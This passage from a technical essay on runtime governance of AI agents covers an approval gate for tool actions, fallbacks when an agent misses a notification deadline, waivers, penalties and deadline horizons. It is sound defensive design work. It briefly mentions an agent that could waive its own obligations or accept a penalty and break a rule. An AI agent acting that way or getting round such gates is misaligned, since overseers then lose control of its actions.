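Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must clear every tool's actions before they run. It holds each action until somebody approves it, keeps rejected actions blocked, releases no action twice, and blocks everything from a cancelled run. It blocked every failure Khan had measured, provided that all actions went through it. In 20 retail conversations from τ-bench, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. It cannot recall an action after releasing it.

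Under these rules, if the timer cancels the agent's run at 14:07, SoundGate will also refuse a notification that the agent tries to send at 14:08. The fallback must then send the message under a different run identifier. But SoundGate detects duplicates only within one run, so if the agent had already sent the message at 14:06, SoundGate would not detect the duplicate. The fallback therefore has to check the list of open obligations before sending the message.

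If the agent resumes later, it also needs an accurate account of the stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a failure in which a stop closes an open approval request and the model then receives the message "denied, do not retry". The agent could then conclude that someone had forbidden it to notify the owner.

### Starting the fallback in time

A fallback is a prepared response by something other than the agent. Suppose a separate program needs up to two minutes to deliver the message, and the software reads the timer once a minute. The program must start within eight minutes of the isolation. But up to a minute can pass between readings, so the company has to make the fallback due at minute seven:

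*s* ≤ *k* − *f* − *r* = 10 − 2 − 1 = 7

Here *s* is the time the fallback becomes due, *k* is the horizon, *f* is the longest time the fallback can take, and *r* is the interval between readings.

If the agent isolates laptop 7 at 14:00:30 and the software reads the timer on each full minute, the deadline is 14:10:30:

| Reading | Time since the isolation | Fallback due at minute seven | Fallback due at minute eight |
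|---|---|---|---|
| 14:07 | 6 min 30 s | Waits | Waits |
| 14:08 | 7 min 30 s | Starts, and finishes by 14:10 | Waits |
| 14:09 | 8 min 30 s | Already running | Starts, and may finish as late as 14:11 |

Waiting until minute eight can therefore make the message thirty seconds late.

Mechanisms that repair a failed agent are often too slow to serve as the fallback. In *Wactorz* (2026), a system for agents that write their own code, a supervisor restarts crashed agents. After repeated crashes, the delay between restarts grows to as much as an hour, because outages in an agent's dependencies usually end. That delay is sensible for an agent that only has to come back eventually, but the owner of laptop 7 may wait far longer than ten minutes.

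An unfinished task can't always be handed to another agent. In *HearthNet* (2026), a smart-home system, a central agent reassigns a task only if another working agent has the necessary capability and the task can get fresh authorisation. Otherwise, the task goes into a queue for later attempts or to a human operator.

People can also be the fallback, but they may need more than two minutes. If a security officer needs up to six minutes, the alert must reach the officer by minute three. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the volume of agent activity can tire human supervisors and lead them to trust the system too readily, so a company should not assume someone will respond to every alert.

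If the notification needs approval, the company must also decide what happens when nobody responds. Khan describes an optional timer for SoundGate that rejects an action if approval takes too long. In a test with a half-second limit, the rejected action stayed blocked even when a valid approval arrived later. Rejection is a safe default for a payment, but it means a notification isn't sent if the approver is slow. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead lets a system defer an action until a condition holds. If the condition doesn't hold by a deadline, the system decides again and often pauses the agent or escalates the case. Escalation suits the notification better, as long as it leaves enough time for the fallback.

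### When the agent and the fallback fail together

Suppose the agent misses the ten-minute deadline in 10% of isolations, and the fallback fails in 5% of those cases. The share of owners who get no message in time is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 0.5%. In 1,000 isolations, the agent would miss 100 notifications and the fallback would deliver 95 of them, leaving five owners uninformed. These figures are only illustrative.

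The calculation is correct only if 5% is the fallback's failure rate in cases where the agent has already failed. If the company measured that rate while the mail server was working normally, it leaves out failures that affect both the agent and the fallback. Suppose 20 of the agent's 100 missed notifications happen because the mail server is down, and the fallback uses the same server. The fallback then fails in all 20 cases and in 5% of the other 80, which adds four. As a result, 24 owners get no message in time, instead of the five originally calculated.

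A phone call from a separate system would not depend on the mail server, but it would still fail if the company had no contact details for the owner. To reduce this risk, the monitor can block an isolation until the software has saved an email address and a phone number for the fallback.

With a fallback, the owner's notification depends on the timer running, the fallback starting when it is due, and the message arriving within two minutes, rather than on the language model's choices. The company has moved the liveness assumption from the agent to another component. A second timer could monitor the first, but then the company has to assume that the second timer works.

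Moving the assumption is still useful, because a short program that sends a fixed message is much easier to test than a language model. Khan proves that SoundGate never releases an action it should block, however its approval timer behaves. The proof does not cover whether the timer will run, which Khan leaves to the deployer.

### Waiving an obligation

Sometimes the required action should not happen at all, for example when the company is investigating the owner of laptop 7. The company then needs a way to waive the obligation before the fallback starts.

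AgenticRei, the policy system presented in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, includes waivers called dispensations. In one example, an agent makes large payments for a company. A treasury officer's approval permits a payment, but the agent must still report payments above a certain amount to the US financial-crime authority within 15 days. If the recipient belongs to a legally exempt group, a dispensation removes the obligation to report. A separate rule gives the dispensation priority over the obligation, so the result does not depend on the order in which the software reads the rules.

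The policy can also name the authority whose approval counts. This matters for waivers, because an agent that could waive its own obligations would never have to meet them. However, the AgenticRei prototype only simulates credential verification and does not yet check cryptographic signatures.

In AgenticRei, the software creates an obligation before it returns the result of the permitted action, so this step does not depend on the agent. The agent must then fulfil the obligation, and AgenticRei monitors this through deadlines and later audits. It escalates only after an obligation has expired, so for the ten-minute rule a company would have to start the fallback earlier, at minute seven.

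The paper leaves open what should count as proof that an agent has met its obligation. One proposal is a digitally signed confirmation from the recipient. For the laptop rule, this would be stronger evidence than a receipt from the mail tool, but an owner without a network connection may be unable to send it.

### Penalties and remedies after a missed deadline

Research on access control dealt with similar duties long before AI agents. Hilty, Basin and Pretschner (2005), in *On Obligations*, studied conditions that apply after somebody has received personal data, such as a requirement to delete it within a month. They use "enforcement" more broadly than Schneider, to include detecting a violation and responding to it, for example with a penalty. If a monitor can observe the required action, it can check at the end of the period whether the person has done it and, if not, lower their trust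 rating or start legal action.

Often the monitor cannot observe the action. In one of their examples, agency A gives agency B a citizen's record, which B must delete within 90 days. A cannot see inside B's systems, so Hilty and colleagues replace the original duty with steps that A can check:

1. Before receiving the record, B accepts future audits and a penalty for keeping the record too long.
2. After 90 days, A may ask an independent auditor whether B has deleted it.
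3. The auditor reports any violation within a day.
4. A then applies the penalty.

The goal is now that A penalises B within 30 days of a missed deadline. This is another bounded liveness requirement, but here A must take the required action, and the analysis assumes that A follows its own rules. The guarantee holds only if A orders an audit whenever there is a violation. If audits are random, much depends on whether the threat of a penalty deters B. Even if A penalises B on time, B may still have the record.

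An agent can also choose to break a rule and accept the penalty. Tummala (2023), in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, describes agents that choose the plan with the lowest total penalty, except in emergencies such as saving a life. Such an agent can still choose a plan when every available one breaks some rule. But a penalty can influence only an agent that considers it when planning, and a language model may not do so reliably.

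For an AI agent, restricting its later actions may be more effective. After a missed notification, the company could require a person to approve each further isolation. A blocking monitor can enforce this rule, but it does not help the owner who is already waiting.

An owner who is not notified in time needs a remedy. The rule language in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) can require an event within a certain time and use the word "otherwise" to introduce what must happen if the deadline is missed. A company could write that the agent must notify the owner within ten minutes, otherwise the help desk must phone within thirty. The owner would still learn what happened, though late. The help desk can also miss its deadline, so its duty needs its own timer.

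### Choosing the horizon

Sometimes the circumstances determine the horizon. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines an agent that organises medical evacuations, where one deadline comes from the "golden hour", the period after a serious injury when treatment is thought to help most. The company has more freedom to choose the horizon for a notification about a laptop.

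To see what a shorter or longer horizon costs, suppose the company observes 1,000 isolations without a fallback. The agent has notified 600 owners by minute 2, 800 by minute 5, 850 by minute 7, 900 by minute 10, 915 by minute 27 and 920 by minute 30. If the fallback starts as soon as it is due, these invented figures give the following results:

| Horizon | Fallback due | Fallbacks started | Cases in which the agent would have met the deadline anyway |
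|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Minute 2 | 400 | 200 |
| 10 minutes | Minute 7 | 150 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | Minute 27 | 85 | 5 |

With a five-minute horizon, half of the fallbacks are unnecessary. If the fallback only sends an email, some owners get two messages, which does little harm. If it alerts a security officer, the officer gets 200 needless alerts and may start to ignore them. With a thirty-minute horizon, almost every fallback is necessary, but 85 owners hear nothing for at least 27 minutes.

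The company can reduce unnecessary fallbacks without changing the horizon by making the fallback faster. If the program needs at most 20 seconds and the software reads the timer every 10 seconds, the fallback can be due as late as nine and a half minutes after the isolation. This gives the agent two and a half more minutes to write to the owner itself.

Different machines may also need different horizons. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* recommends setting its time limits per agent and, where useful, per type of task. If the team responsible for a payment server needs an explanation within three minutes, then with the original two-minute fallback and one reading a minute, the fallback is due at the moment of isolation. It is then simpler for the software to send a standard message with every isolation and let the agent explain the reason later.
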